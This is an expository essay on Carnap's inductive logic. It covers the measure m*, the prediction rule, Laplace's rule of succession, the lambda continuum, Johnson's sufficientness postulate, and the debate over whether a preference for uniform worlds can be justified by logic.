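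Kaneko (2012), in *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic*, attributes the advantage of regular worlds to the small number of Q-properties that occur in them, since fewer Q-properties mean fewer isomorphic state descriptions. This is true of a world with a single Q-property, but not in general. In a village of 98 young women, one old woman and one young man, three Q-properties occur, and the structure has 9,900 state descriptions. In a village of fifty young women and fifty old women, only two Q-properties occur, but the structure has about 10^29. The number depends on how evenly the individuals are spread over the Q-properties, so m* also gives a relatively high measure to a world with a few exceptions to a general pattern.

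Before any observation, someone who adopts m* expects the world to be mixed. The structure in which all 101 individuals are P has the same weight as the structure in which 50 are, and the prior probability that the individuals are all alike, either all P or all not P, is 2/102, or about 2 per cent. Each uniform world is far more probable than any single mixed one, but there are vastly more mixed worlds.

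Someone who adopts m* starts with no opinion about how common P is, since every number of Ps from 0 to N is equally probable, and can form one from observations. For a hundred individuals, the probability that from 40 to 60 are P is 21/101, or about 21 per cent, under m*, compared with about 96 per cent under m†.

In 1950 Carnap offered this built-in bias as a replacement for the principle that nature is uniform. Earlier philosophers had tried to justify induction by assuming that this principle was true of the world. Someone who chooses a measure makes no claim about the world, but it is a further question whether logic alone can justify choosing m*.

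### What Carnap claimed for m*

Carnap was much more confident about symmetry than about giving structures equal weight. In 1945 he wrote that there were "good and even compelling reasons" for requiring symmetry and that he could hardly accept any measure without it, but that he could not claim the same for equal weights on structures. Writers of the classical period would have justified both by the principle of indifference. But individuals have no logical features that distinguish them, whereas structures do. "All are P" differs in form from "50 are P and 51 are not", so there is no similar argument for treating structures alike.

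Carnap thought that the simplicity of m* might influence the choice of measure but was not a sufficient reason for choosing it. He held that m* had to be justified by its consequences, not by its definition alone. These consequences are the degrees of confirmation it produces for the kinds of inference that people actually make. This fits his idea of explication, and it makes the case for m* depend partly on judgements about which inferences are reasonable.

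The 1950 book is, if anything, more cautious. Carnap said in the preface that he developed the theory of m* chiefly to give a concrete example. He did not claim that it was "a perfectly adequate explicatum", or the only adequate one. He thought it was enough for the time being if the theory was better than earlier methods, "if indeed it is", and he expected that people might find better ones.

He also pointed out that, for any two inductive methods, there are some state descriptions in which a person betting by the first does better than a person betting by the second, and others in which the reverse is true. If a is P and b is not, for example, someone who relies on m* will give "b is P" a probability of 2/3 after seeing a, while someone who relies on m†, which Carnap had rejected, will give it only 1/2 and so do better.

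As far as Carnap knew, nobody had specified a consistent inductive method that allows learning from experience until he published m* in 1945. By 1955 he had found infinitely many others, some with advantages of their own, but none seemed to him as simple to define.

We can construct some of these other measures by mixing m* and m†. Averaging the two for every state description gives a measure that is still regular and symmetrical. On this measure "a and c are both P" has probability 7/24, halfway between 1/3 and 1/4, so finding that a is P raises the probability that c is P from 1/2 to 7/12. Other proportions can raise it to any value between 1/2 and 2/3. All these mixtures treat individuals alike and allow learning, so neither requirement gives a reason to prefer m* to the rest.

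## The predictions m* makes

Other measures besides m* are also symmetric and allow learning from experience, so Carnap had to defend m* by the probabilities it gives. Most of these follow from a short rule for predicting the properties of the next individual, which we can derive from the formula for m*.

### Width and the prediction rule

Q-properties are the most specific properties in the language, and every property that an individual could have covers one or more of them. In the census, "woman" means "young woman or old woman", so it covers two Q-properties. The *width* of a property is the number of Q-properties it covers. "Young woman" has a width of 1, "woman" has a width of 2, and "woman or old" has a width of 3, because it leaves out only young men. A property's *relative width* is its width divided by k, the number of Q-properties in the language, so the relative width of "woman"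 is 2/4.

Suppose someone has observed s individuals and knows which Q-property each of them has. Let n1 be the number with the first Q-property, n2 the number with the second, and so on up to nk. Since unexamined individuals don't affect the calculation, we can treat these s individuals as the whole world. The evidence e is then a state description, and its measure is

m*(e) = n1! n2! ... nk! (k − 1)! / (s + k − 1)!

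Let h be the hypothesis that the next individual has the first Q-property. Then "e and h" is a state description of a world with s + 1 individuals, and n1 has grown by one:

m*(e and h) = (n1 + 1)! n2! ... nk! (k − 1)! / (s + k)!

When we divide this by m*(e), nearly everything cancels, which leaves

c*(h, e) = (n1 + 1) / (s + k)

Now take any property M of width w. No individual can have two Q-properties, so the probability that the next individual has M is the sum of the probabilities for the w Q-properties that M covers. Each contributes 1 plus the number of observed individuals that have it. If s1 of the s observed individuals have M, the sum is

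c*(the next individual has M, e) = (s1 + w) / (s + k)

The rule uses only s and s1 from the evidence, so it also works for someone who recorded only which individuals had M. Carnap stated the rule in 1945. The general theorem behind it covers predictions about a second sample of any size. Kaneko found no proof of this theorem in Carnap's books and supplied one.

For example, suppose the census-taker has met ten people: five young women, two old women, two young men and one old man. The probability that the next person is a young woman is (5 + 1)/(10 + 4) = 6/14. For an old woman it is 3/14, and for a woman of either age it is (7 + 2)/(10 + 4) = 9/14.

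We can rewrite the rule as a weighted average:

(s1 + w)/(s + k) = [s/(s + k)] × (s1/s) + [k/(s + k)] × (w/k)

Carnap called the observed frequency s1/s the empirical factor and the relative width w/k the logical factor, because the rules of the language determine the relative width. Before any observation, the probability equals the logical factor. After that, the logical factor counts for as much as k observations, so the two factors have equal weight when s equals k. (Carnap later replaced k in this role with an adjustable number, λ.) If "young woman" has a relative width of 1/4 and 80 per cent of the people in every sample are young women, its probability changes as follows.

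| People observed | Young women among them | Weight of the observed frequency | Probability that the next person is a young woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.714 | 0.643 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.833 | 0.708 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.926 | 0.759 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.962 | 0.779 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.996 | 0.798 |

When part of the next person's description is already known, the rule can be applied to only the people in the sample who share it. If the census-taker hears that the next person is a woman, only the seven women in the sample matter. Five of them are young, so the probability that she is young is (5 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 2/3. People using m* can therefore learn about correlations. After a thousand men, all of them young, the probability that the next man is young is 1001/1002, whereas m† would leave it at 1/2.

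### Laplace's rule of succession

In a language with a single predicate P, k is 2 and the width of P is 1, so the prediction rule becomes (s1 + 1)/(s + 2). This is the *rule of succession* of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He derived it by assuming that an event has an unknown chance of happening and that all values of this chance from 0 to 1 are equally probable.

In his sunrise example, Laplace counted 1,826,213 days in five thousand years of history and concluded that the odds on the sun rising tomorrow were 1,826,214 to 1. Many later writers ridiculed him for this, but Zabell (1989) points out in *The Rule of Succession* that Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. His figure applies only to a person whose whole evidence is the run of sunrises. An astronomer who bet at those odds would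 violate Carnap's requirement of total evidence.

The rule also holds without an unknown chance. Zabell traces a finite version to the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, who published it in 1799. They considered drawing without replacement from an urn with a fixed number of white and black tickets. If every possible number of white tickets is equally probable, the probability that the next ticket is white is again (s1 + 1)/(s + 2), whatever the size of the urn. m* gives the same prior for one predicate, so its simplest case appeared almost 150 years before Carnap published the measure.

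The urn also helps with an objection from Keynes, which Psillos and Stergiou set out. Keynes thought the rule inconsistent because its derivation allows the event's probability to be anything from 0 to 1, while the rule itself implies a probability of 1/2 before any trial. The two are compatible in the urn case because the equal probabilities belong to hypotheses about how many white tickets the urn contains, and the 1/2 belongs to the hypothesis that the next ticket is white.

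Carnap had a different complaint: Laplace and his successors stated the rule for any property. For the ten people the census-taker met, the rule gives "young woman" a probability of 6/12 and "old woman" 3/12, which add up to 9/12. But it gives "woman" 8/12 when applied directly. Its probabilities for the four Q-properties add up to 14/12, although exactly one of these properties must be true of the next person. The prediction rule for m* gives them 6/14, 3/14, 3/14 and 2/14, which add up to 1, and the probability of "woman" is the sum of the first two.

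The contradiction arises even before any observation, because Laplace's rule then gives every property a probability of 1/2. Carnap thought it clear that having all of three basic properties must be less probable than having at least one of them. These two properties have relative widths of 1/8 and 7/8, which are also their prior probabilities under m*. Laplace's rule is consistent if we apply it only to one property and its negation, but then it gives no probabilities for finer distinctions. Carnap's remedy covers every property in the language, but its probabilities depend on which predicates the language has.

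### Projecting the observed frequency

A simpler rule, called the *straight rule*, takes the observed frequency of a property as the probability that the next individual has it. If three observed individuals all have M, the straight rule assigns probability 1 to the fourth having M. Carnap found this "hardly acceptable", since a person who followed the rule would have to accept a bet that the fourth does at any odds. Under m* the probability would be 4/5 in a language with one predicate, or 4/7 for a property like "young woman" in the census.

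The straight rule gives certainty after a single case. A prior that agreed with it would have to give zero weight to every world in which some individuals have M and others lack it, so the prior could not be regular. The prediction rule for m* never gives a probability of 0 or 1 to a property that an individual could have or lack, because w is always at least 1 and less than k.

### From a population to a sample, and back

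*Direct inference* goes from a population to a sample of it. Suppose we know that seven of ten balls are black and three are white, and want the probability that a sample of three contains exactly two black ones. Any symmetrical measure makes all arrangements of the seven black balls equally probable, so we only need to count samples. There are 120 ways to choose three balls from ten. We can choose two of the seven black balls in 21 ways and one of the three white balls in 3 ways, so 63 of the 120 samples contain exactly two black balls, and the probability is 0.525.

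In general, let n1 of n individuals have M and let n2 lack it. The probability that a sample of s contains s1 individuals with M and s2 without it is

C(n1, s1) × C(n2, s2) / C(n, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The width of M does not appear, and neither does anything peculiar to m*, which is why Carnap and the classical writers agree on these cases. The most probable samples are those whose proportion of M is close to the population's. But as Kaneko observes, we seldom have information about a whole population when we make an inductive inference.

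Statisticians more often need to go from a sample to the population, and here the choice of measure matters. Suppose someone has drawn five of the ten balls, four black and one white, and the language has only the predicate "black". To find the probability that the other five are all black, we apply the prediction rule five times, counting each predicted ball as if we had observed it:

5/7 × 6/8 × 7/9 × 8/10 × 9/11 = 3/11

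If the first five balls drawn are four black and one white, m* gives a probability of about 27 per cent that the next five are all black. It gives about 30 per cent for four black and one white, which is the most probable result and matches the sample. Under m† the two figures would be about 3 and 16 per cent, and they would be the same if the first five balls had all been white.

### Analogy

People often argue that because two things are alike in some ways, they are probably alike in another. The argument seems stronger the more the two things have in common, but it is hard to say how much each similarity should count. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum had asked whether such a similarity raises the probability at all, but could not prove from her axioms that it does. Carnap thought she and others had failed because the answer depends on widths, which earlier theories ignored.

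Let M1 be the combination of all the properties that we know b and c to share, and M2 the combination of all the properties that we know b to have. Their widths are w1 and w2. Since M2 says more than M1, w2 is smaller than w1. If we know only that c has M1, the probability that c also has M2 is w2/w1. Once we add what we know about b, we have one observed individual with M1, and it has M2 as well, so the narrower version of the prediction rule gives

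c*(c has M2, evidence) = (w2 + 1) / (w1 + 1)

A language for mushrooms with the predicates "red", "spotted" and "poisonous" has eight Q-properties. If we know that b and c are both red and spotted, and that b is poisonous, then w1 is 2 and w2 is 1, and the probability that c is poisonous rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If we know only that both are red and that b is poisonous, the widths are 4 and 2, and the probability rises to 3/5. If we know nothing about c, it rises to 5/9.

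So a closer similarity gives more support, but not much more. Even if two mushrooms shared twenty properties, the probability that they also shared the twenty-first would be only 2/3. Carnap was content with this, since people generally regard a single analogy as weak evidence. Several analogues give much more support. If ten red and spotted mushrooms were all poisonous, the probability that c is poisonous too would be 11/12, and it approaches 1 as the number of such mushrooms grows.

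The result is less satisfactory if b and c differ in a known respect. Suppose that b is red, spotted and poisonous, and that c is red. The probability that c is poisonous is 3/5. If we then learn that c has no spots, the probability falls to 1/2, because only red things without spots now count as evidence, and b has spots. A single known difference therefore cancels the effect of every similarity. In *Analogy and Confirmation Theory*, Hesse concluded that Carnap's original system was too weak to account for arguments from analogy, though she thought that a later version could.

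### Varied evidence

Scientists prefer to test a law on many kinds of specimen. Carnap imagined three physicists testing the law that metals expand when heated, each with a hundred pieces of metal. The first uses only iron, the second uses iron and copper, and the third uses six different metals. If all the pieces expand, the third physicist has the best reason to trust the law.

In 1939 the American philosopher Ernest Nagel argued that facts like this make it doubtful whether degrees of confirmation can be numbers. The strength of the evidence seems to depend on how many instances there are, how many kinds they come from and how they are distributed, and he saw no general way to combine these factors on one scale. He described nine possible series of successful tests on specimens of two kinds. The smallest had 50 specimens of one kind and none of the other, and the largest had 198 of one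 kind and 2 of the other.

Carnap agreed that variety matters but replied that m* ranks all nine series in a sensible order. On his calculation, the five with a good or fairly good balance come above the four with a bad one. The series with 50 specimens of each kind makes the law more than four times as probable as the series with 198 of one kind and 2 of the other does, though it has half as many specimens. He also reported a general theorem to the same effect, which he thought too complicated to print.

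We can reproduce this ratio in a simple case. Suppose a laboratory has 200 pieces of iron and 200 pieces of copper, all labelled, and the law says that all 400 expand when heated. The predicates are "iron" and "expands". Given the labels, m* makes every number of expanding iron pieces from 0 to 200 equally probable, and does the same separately for copper. If n pieces of iron have expanded in tests and none has failed to, the probability that all 200 would expand is (n + 1)/201. To get the probability of the law, we multiply the figures for the two metals:

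- 50 iron and 50 copper: 51/201 × 51/201, or about 6.4 per cent
- 198 iron and 2 copper: 199/201 × 3/201, or about 1.5 per cent

However, this depends on the labels. Suppose the pieces have none, and the physicist finds out what each one is made of only when testing it. Applying the prediction rule repeatedly then gives the law a probability of (s + 2)(s + 3)/(402 × 403) after s successful tests, however many of the pieces were iron. A hundred pieces of iron now support the law as well as fifty of each metal, and both give it a probability of about 6.5 per cent. Carnap's formula for the probability of a law, in the same paper, gives the same result.

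This is because someone who has found a hundred pieces of iron and no copper should, under m*, expect about 98 per cent of the remaining pieces to be iron, and tests on iron are good evidence about iron. That expectation is reasonable if the pieces turned up by chance, but not if the physicist chose the iron ones on purpose. Carnap's answer to Nagel therefore works only when the evidence already includes how common each kind is. Achinstein (1963), in *Variety and Analogy in Confirmation Theory*, went further, arguing that no confirmation function that meets Carnap's requirements can take account of either variety or analogy.

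### Agreement with practice

Carnap offered m* as a reconstruction of what people already believe. He distinguished between showing that such a reconstruction is faithful and showing that the beliefs themselves are valid. Euclid's axioms, for example, were accepted because they agreed with what surveyors and builders believed about space, and on Carnap's account more than two thousand years passed before Gauss critically examined whether they were true. In a 1951 talk, *Inductive Logic and Science*, Carnap compared using inductive logic to using a good map as a tourist. A scientist who knows how well the evidence supports each hypothesis still has to choose among them, but can make a better-informed choice.

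The results of m* mattered more to Carnap than its definition because people already have views about whether three instances justify certainty, or whether varied tests are better than repetitive ones, and can compare the results with those views. They can't check the decision to weight structure descriptions equally in the same way, because nobody has habits of reasoning about structure descriptions.

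These views are mostly too vague to identify one measure. Carnap acknowledged that a measure can be compared with ordinary inductive thinking only where that thinking is precise enough. Practice clearly counts against m†, and probably against the straight rule for small samples. But we cannot tell from it whether one positive instance should raise a probability from 1/2 to 2/3, as it does under m*, or only to 7/12, as it does under the average of m* and m†.

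Reichenbach had proposed judging rules by their success instead of their agreement with practice. He argued that the straight rule leads in the long run to approximately the right frequency, if there is a stable one. Carnap thought this an important first step, but pointed out that infinitely many other rules do the same, including the prediction rule for m*. He wanted to compare rules by the overall gains and losses of people who used them to place a comprehensive system of bets, and admitted that nobody had yet formulated that task exactly.

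## The lambda continuum: many measures in place of one

In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap observed that scientists and statisticians were using many incompatible methods of inference and that none of them had convinced the others. He left open whether someone would find a single valid method, but he was inclined to think none existed. He arranged infinitely many methods on a scale instead of defending m*.

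### One rule with an adjustable number

Under m*, the logical factor counts for as much as k observations. Carnap replaced k in this role with a number λ (lambda), which can have any positive value. Suppose there are k mutually exclusive properties, and that s_j of the s observed individuals have the property j. The probability that the next individual has it is then

(s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ)

This is still an average of the observed frequency s_j/s, with weight s, and the prior value 1/k, with weight λ. For a property of width w, the prior value is w/k. Carnap gave no theoretical reason for using s as the weight of the observed frequency. He thought none was needed, since the choice involves no assertion and simplifies the system.

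The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), explained the rule with an imaginary sample. He added λ imaginary individuals to the real ones, λ/k of each of the k kinds, and took the frequency of a kind in the enlarged sample as the probability that the next individual is of that kind. With two kinds, P and not-P, and λ = 10, if all ten real individuals are P, the enlarged sample has fifteen Ps in twenty, so the probability of another P is 3/4.

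If λ is 0, there are no imaginary individuals and the rule becomes the straight rule. If λ equals k, there is one imaginary individual of each kind, which gives c*. As λ grows without limit, the imaginary individuals outweigh any real sample, so the probability stays at 1/k, which gives c†. Carnap treated 0 and infinity as the limits of his scale.

| λ | After 1 P in 1 | After 10 Ps in 10 | After 100 Ps in 100 |
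|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight rule) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (c*) | 2/3 | 11/12 | 101/102 |
| 10 | 6/11 | 3/4 | 21/22 |
| unlimited (c†) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two people who use different finite values of λ can make very different predictions from a small sample, but their predictions will end up close together if they see enough of the same evidence.

Each λ also determines a measure, because multiplying its predictions gives the weight of each state description. With λ = 10, the probability that three individuals are all P is 1/2 × 6/11 × 7/12 = 7/44. The next table gives the weights of the four structures for three individuals.

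| λ | three P | two P | one P | no P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 5/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 5/16 |
| 2 (m*) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 7/44 | 15/44 | 15/44 | 7/44 |
| unlimited (m†) | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

A λ below 2 gives uniform structures even more weight than m* does, and a λ above 2 gives mixed structures more weight.

Carnap also left open whether λ should depend on k. Under m* it does, so each new predicate doubles λ and slows learning. If λ stays at 2 instead, learning that one villager is a woman raises the probability that another is a woman from 1/2 to 2/3, whether or not the census also records age.

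### Johnson's postulate

The λ rule follows from a few conditions, although many other formulas could combine a frequency with a prior value. The measure must be regular and symmetrical, which means it treats all individuals alike, and it must also treat the k properties alike. The number of unexamined individuals must make no difference. The most important condition is that the probability that the next individual has a property depends only on the sample size and how many individuals in the sample have that property. If five of ten villagers are young women, the probability that the next villager is a young woman must be the same whether the other five are all old men or a mixture.

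Philosophers call this last condition *Johnson's sufficientness postulate*, after W. E. Johnson, who also stated the symmetry condition before Carnap did. In *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, Simon Huttegger credits Johnson with deriving essentially the same rule more than two decades before Carnap. Johnson's derivation was published only after his death and had gaps, which Zabell later filled. Paris (2017) notes in *An Observation on Carnap’s Continuum and Stochastic Independencies* that the mathematician John Kemeny found the result independently.

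The main step is short. Let f(n) be the probability that the next individual has a certain property when n of the s observed individuals have it. Suppose that a individuals in the sample have property A and b have property B. Now change one individual from B to A and leave the others as they were. The probabilities of all the properties must still add up to 1, so A gains exactly what B loses:

f(a + 1) − f(a) = f(b) − f(b − 1)

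If there is a third property, the remaining individuals can have it. We can then keep a at 0 and let b be any number from 1 to s, and the equation shows that f rises by the same amount at every step. Unless that amount is zero, f(n) must have the form (n + λ/k)/(s + λ). By symmetry, seeing an A and then a B must be as probable as seeing a B and then an A, so λ is the same for every sample size.

With only two properties, the argument fails. If a is 0, b has to be s, so the equation shows only that the first step equals the last. Johnson's postulate is also empty in this case, since the number of Ps and the size of the sample already determine the number of non-Ps. For example, the average of m* and m† satisfies all the conditions when k is 2. After three observations, it gives the next individual the following probabilities of being P:

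- no Ps in three: 0.30
- one P in three: 0.46
- two Ps in three: 0.54
- three Ps in three: 0.70

The steps are 0.16, 0.08 and 0.16, and no λ produces them. To get the rule for k = 2, we have to assume equal steps. A separate condition in Carnap's 1952 book makes them equal by requiring λ to be the same for all samples.

The conditions so far also allow some negative values of λ. Someone drawing without replacement from a pack of 52 cards, after seeing n hearts in s cards, should assign a probability of (13 − n)/(52 − s) to the next card being a heart. This is the λ rule with k = 4 and λ = −52. Huttegger notes that the weights must be positive if the observations can go on forever, which they cannot with a pack of cards. Positive instantial relevance also excludes this case, because each heart drawn makes another less probable.

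Johnson's postulate rules out an inference that seems reasonable. Suppose the census-taker uses the average of m* and m† for the four kinds of villager. If the first two villagers are both young men, the probability that the third is an old woman is about 0.199. If they are a young man and a young woman, it is about 0.213. No old woman has appeared in either case, but the varied sample is evidence that the village is varied, which makes a new kind of villager more likely. Under the postulate, the two probabilities must be equal, and λ stays the same however uniform or varied the sample turns out to be.

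Paris also points out that the rule connects seemingly unrelated facts. Under m*, finding that two villagers are women raises the probability that two others are both old from 0.300 to about 0.302. This can be defended, since two villagers being the same sex is slight evidence that villagers are alike in general. But few people who accepted the postulate would have guessed this consequence.

### The best λ for a known world

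Carnap looked for a way to compare values of λ without assuming any of them. He supposed that the true state description was already known and asked how well each method would do in that world. Suppose that a proportion r_i of the population has property i, and that someone draws a random sample of s individuals, small compared with the population, and uses the λ rule to estimate r_i. On average, the sample contains s × r_i individuals with the property, with a variance of s × r_i(1 − r_i). The rule also pulls the estimate towards 1/k. The expected squared error is therefore

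[s × r_i(1 − r_i) + λ²(1/k − r_i)²] / (s + λ)²

Let R be the sum of the squares of all the r_i, which is also the probability that two individuals picked at random are of the same kind. Adding up the errors for all k properties gives

[s(1 − R) + λ²(R − 1/k)] / (s + λ)²

The first term in the numerator comes from the accidents of sampling and the other from the pull towards 1/k. A larger λ makes the estimate steadier but pulls it further from the truth. The derivative with respect to λ is zero when λ(R − 1/k) = 1 − R, so the best value is

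λ = (1 − R) / (R − 1/k)

Carnap's 1952 book has the same result. His error formula, which Lewis reproduces, is the one above divided by k, because he averaged the errors over the properties instead of summing them. The sample size drops out, so the best λ depends only on the world. If 90 per cent of individuals are P and 10 per cent are not, then R = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the best λ is 0.18/0.32 = 0.5625. If the split is even, R − 1/k is zero and no finite λ is best, since a larger one always gives a smaller error.

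| Proportions of P and non-P | R | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.5625 |
| 0.79 and 0.21 | 0.67 | about 2, as in m* |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.58 | 5.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.52 | 24 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | no finite value |

Carnap used this result against the straight rule, which many statisticians preferred because its estimates are *unbiased*, meaning right on average over all possible samples. When the proportions are 0.7 and 0.3 and the sample has ten individuals, the straight rule has a mean squared error of 0.021 for each property. With λ = 5.25, the error falls to about 0.014, although the estimates are now biased. Carnap also showed that anyone who knows only that a population is not perfectly uniform can find a λ that beats the straight rule. In a non-uniform population of 100 with two properties, the best λ is at least 0.041, its value when only one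 individual differs from the rest. Every λ between 0 and the best value has a smaller expected error than the straight rule, so 0.041 is an improvement whatever the proportions are.

This is a good argument against λ = 0, but it helps little in choosing among the other values. To find the best λ we need R, which measures how orderly the world is, and people use induction partly to find that out. We could estimate R from a sample, but the estimate would depend on the λ we used. Carnap saw this, and John Lenz's *Carnap on Defining “Degree of Confirmation”* (1956) quotes him as saying that an estimate of a method's success makes sense "only on the basis of a chosen inductive method". Lewis compared the situation to that of a reader whose consumer magazines all rank consumer magazines.

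Lewis then asked which methods at least recommend themselves. Suppose someone with λ = 2 has seen ten Ps in ten from a very large population. They assign probability 11/12 × 12/13 + 1/12 × 2/13 = 67/78 to the next two individuals being of the same kind. If they use this as their estimate of R, the best λ comes out as 11/28, or about 0.39. If they switch to that value and repeat the calculation, they get about 0.07, and further repetitions bring it towards 0. Lewis proved that for any sample exactly one λ recommends itself, and that after a uniform sample it is always 0. But he agreed with Carnap that λ = 0 is unreasonable.

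He suggested looking beyond the λ methods or reconsidering Carnap's measure of accuracy, rather than concluding that every method is unreasonable. The measure does seem to be at fault, because it averages over all the samples a person might have drawn, when this person has already drawn one. Given those ten Ps, the person's current estimate already has the smallest expected squared error by their own probabilities, so they have no reason to switch. This removes the pressure to move λ towards 0, but it also means no one can use the calculation to choose a starting λ.

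### Choosing a method as one chooses a tool

In 1952 Carnap accepted that the choice of λ was a practical one. An inductive method, he wrote, is an instrument for forming a picture of the world and expectations about the future, and a person may change it "just as he changes a saw or an automobile". Someone dissatisfied with a method can consider how well its predictions have turned out, how easy it is to calculate with, and even how elegant it is. If it seems to give too little weight to experience, they can move to a smaller λ. On this view, the choice of a method is neither true nor false, although facts about the methods can influence it.

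The comparison fits badly with the idea that a prior determines in advance how someone will respond to every observation. Suppose a person starts with λ = 2 and plans to change to λ = 0.5 if the first ten observations are all alike. Taken together, their predictions come from neither measure. If the plan is coherent at all, it amounts to a different prior outside Carnap's scale. If they had no plan and changed λ because the predictions had gone badly, they were learning from experience in a way that their inductive logic did not describe.

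Lenz objected to choosing methods by their performance, and in 1956 and 1957 Carnap worked on a reply, *On the Choice of an Inductive Method*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Inductive Logic*, he came to think during this period that choosing a method based on particular experiences was legitimate, but inferior to a more principled choice made within a theoretical framework chosen beforehand. He also separated two problems that he thought people had confused: which axioms to adopt, and which method to choose among those the axioms allow. To justify a method, he thought it enough to show that it offers a better prospect than another of reaching a given goal.

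Carnap meant each person to use one λ for every inductive problem, but others have let it vary between problems. Wakker (2002), in *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method*, considers a doctor who must treat a patient without knowing which of several diseases the patient has. The doctor combines a prior probability for each disease with its frequency among earlier patients. λ should be large if the prior information is reliable, and small if the earlier patients closely resemble the new one. The doctor then has a reason to choose one λ over another, but that reason comes from medical knowledge, which a purely logical prior was not supposed to need.

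### The Basic System

Carnap's last work on the subject, "A Basic System of Inductive Logic", removed the requirement that all k properties start out equally probable. Each property j has its own prior probability γ_j (gamma), and these add up to 1. The rule becomes

(s_j + λγ_j) / (s + λ)

Johnson's postulate still holds, and Zabell showed that Johnson's proof can be extended to unequal priors of this kind.

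Carnap looked to the properties themselves to justify the unequal priors. Colours, for instance, form a space in which similar shades lie close together. A colour word that covers a large region of this space can have a higher prior than one that covers a small region. Suppose "red" covers half of the space, "blue" and "yellow" cover a quarter each, and λ is 4. If the first two things observed are both yellow, the probability that the next is yellow is (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2. The probability is 2/6 for red and 1/6 for blue.

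Red was twice as probable as blue before the observations, and it still is. The same would be true if orange had been on the list and every observed thing had been orange, although red is much more like orange than blue is. Under Johnson's postulate, observing one property lowers the probabilities of all unobserved properties by the same proportion. Unequal priors can therefore express the belief that red is more common than blue, but not that orange things are evidence for red ones. To represent this kind of evidence, Carnap added a second set of numbers to the Basic System that measure how similar two properties are. He did not finish his work on the problem of analogy, and others took it up.

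### Analogy between similar properties

Brian Skyrms, an American philosopher, proposed keeping symmetry and giving up Johnson's postulate. His idea, as Huttegger explains it, is to mix several of Carnap's methods. Suppose the colours are red, orange, blue and green, and two methods each have λ = 10. The "warm" method gives red and orange a prior of 0.4 each and blue and green 0.1 each. The "cool" method does the reverse. Someone who starts with equal confidence in both gives every colour a prior of 0.25. A red thing is four times as probable on the warm method, so after seeing one, this person gives that method a probability of 0.8. The probability that the next thing is orange rises from 0.25 to about 0.31, while the probabilities of blue and green fall to about 0.15 each.

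Carnap's own rule could not produce this effect, but the effect fades. More red things can only make the person surer of the warm method, and that method lowers the probability of orange with each new red thing. After three red things in a row the probability of orange is down to about 0.30, and after ten it is about 0.20, lower than at the start. Huttegger traces this to symmetry, which allows observations of one property to affect another only through the initial mixture.

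Costantini, Kuipers and Niiniluoto gave up symmetry as well, letting observations of one property count directly towards others so that the effect would last. But if every red thing counts permanently as a tenth of an orange one, the probability of orange never falls below about 1/11, even in a world where everything is red. Critics see this as a serious fault because they think predictions should approach the observed frequencies in the long run. Huttegger thinks this requirement is wrong where one outcome really influences another. He objects instead that nobody has found axioms from which these rules follow, as Carnap's rule follows from Johnson's postulate, so it is hard to tell what someone who uses them is assuming.

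Patrick Maher developed an idea of Carnap's that helps with the mushroom example, where a single known difference cancelled every similarity. For the predicates "spotted" and "poisonous", we can mix two measures. The first is m* for the full language, which allows the two properties to be connected. The second applies m* to each predicate separately and so treats them as independent. Suppose that b is spotted and poisonous and that c has no spots. Under the first measure, b is irrelevant to whether c is poisonous, and the probability that c is poisonous is 1/2. Under the second, the spots are irrelevant and the probability is 2/3. An equal mixture gives 19/33, or about 0.58, compared with 2/3 if c were spotted like b, so the difference weakens the analogy without destroying it.

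Maher derived his system from axioms, unlike most of the others, but only for two pairs of properties, and he acknowledged problems in extending it. Huttegger also doubts that a hypothesis about independence has much to do with similarity. Even so, the mixture uses only measures that Carnap already had. Paris finds that most recent work on analogy likewise combines members of the λ continuum instead of replacing them. These combinations require choosing more numbers. In the mushroom example, equal shares for the two measures gave 19/33, and other shares would give anything between 1/2 and 2/3.

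## Is a preference for uniform worlds a matter of logic?

Carnap's measures allow learning because they give uniform worlds more weight than m† does, and he wanted logical grounds for this. But he conceded in 1945 that the principle of indifference could not justify giving structures equal weight, and that only the consequences of m* could. These consequences are predictions people already think reasonable, so it is hard to see how m* could give anyone a reason to think so.

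### The circularity charge

Suppose someone has drawn a hundred black balls from an urn and asks why they should expect the next one to be black. A follower of Carnap can answer that the probability is 101/102, by the definition of c*. If the person then asks why they should go by c*, the follower can answer that c*, unlike c†, agrees with good inductive reasoning. But this assumes that such reasoning is good, which is what the person was asking about.

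"c*(h, e) = 101/102" and "c†(h, e) = 1/2" are both analytic, meaning that their truth follows from the meanings of their terms. But they are about different functions, so a person can accept both and still not know how to bet. Carnap avoided having to claim that nature is uniform, but anyone who doubted that claim can now doubt that c* is the right function to use.

Fine (1973), in *Logical (Conditional) Probability*, quotes a similar challenge from Max Black, who asked how a priori truths, knowable without experience, could bear on "the practical problem of anticipating the unknown". Carnap replied that anyone who applies a degree of confirmation also asserts the evidence e, which is factual. That is true, but two people who assert the same e can still use different functions and expect different things. Fine adds that the arguments for choosing one function over another draw on our purposes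 and our long experience of inductive reasoning. If so, logic alone does not determine which function is best.

A defender of Carnap might point out that we also judge rules of deduction partly by whether they fit inferences we already accept, but we can check deductions against the state descriptions too. If someone doubts that "a and b are both P" entails "a is P", we can go through the state descriptions and find none in which the first sentence is true and the second false. If they doubt that "a is P" supports "c is P" to degree 2/3, we find that c is P in half of the state descriptions in which a is P. We get 2/3 only by using Carnap's weights, which are what they doubt.

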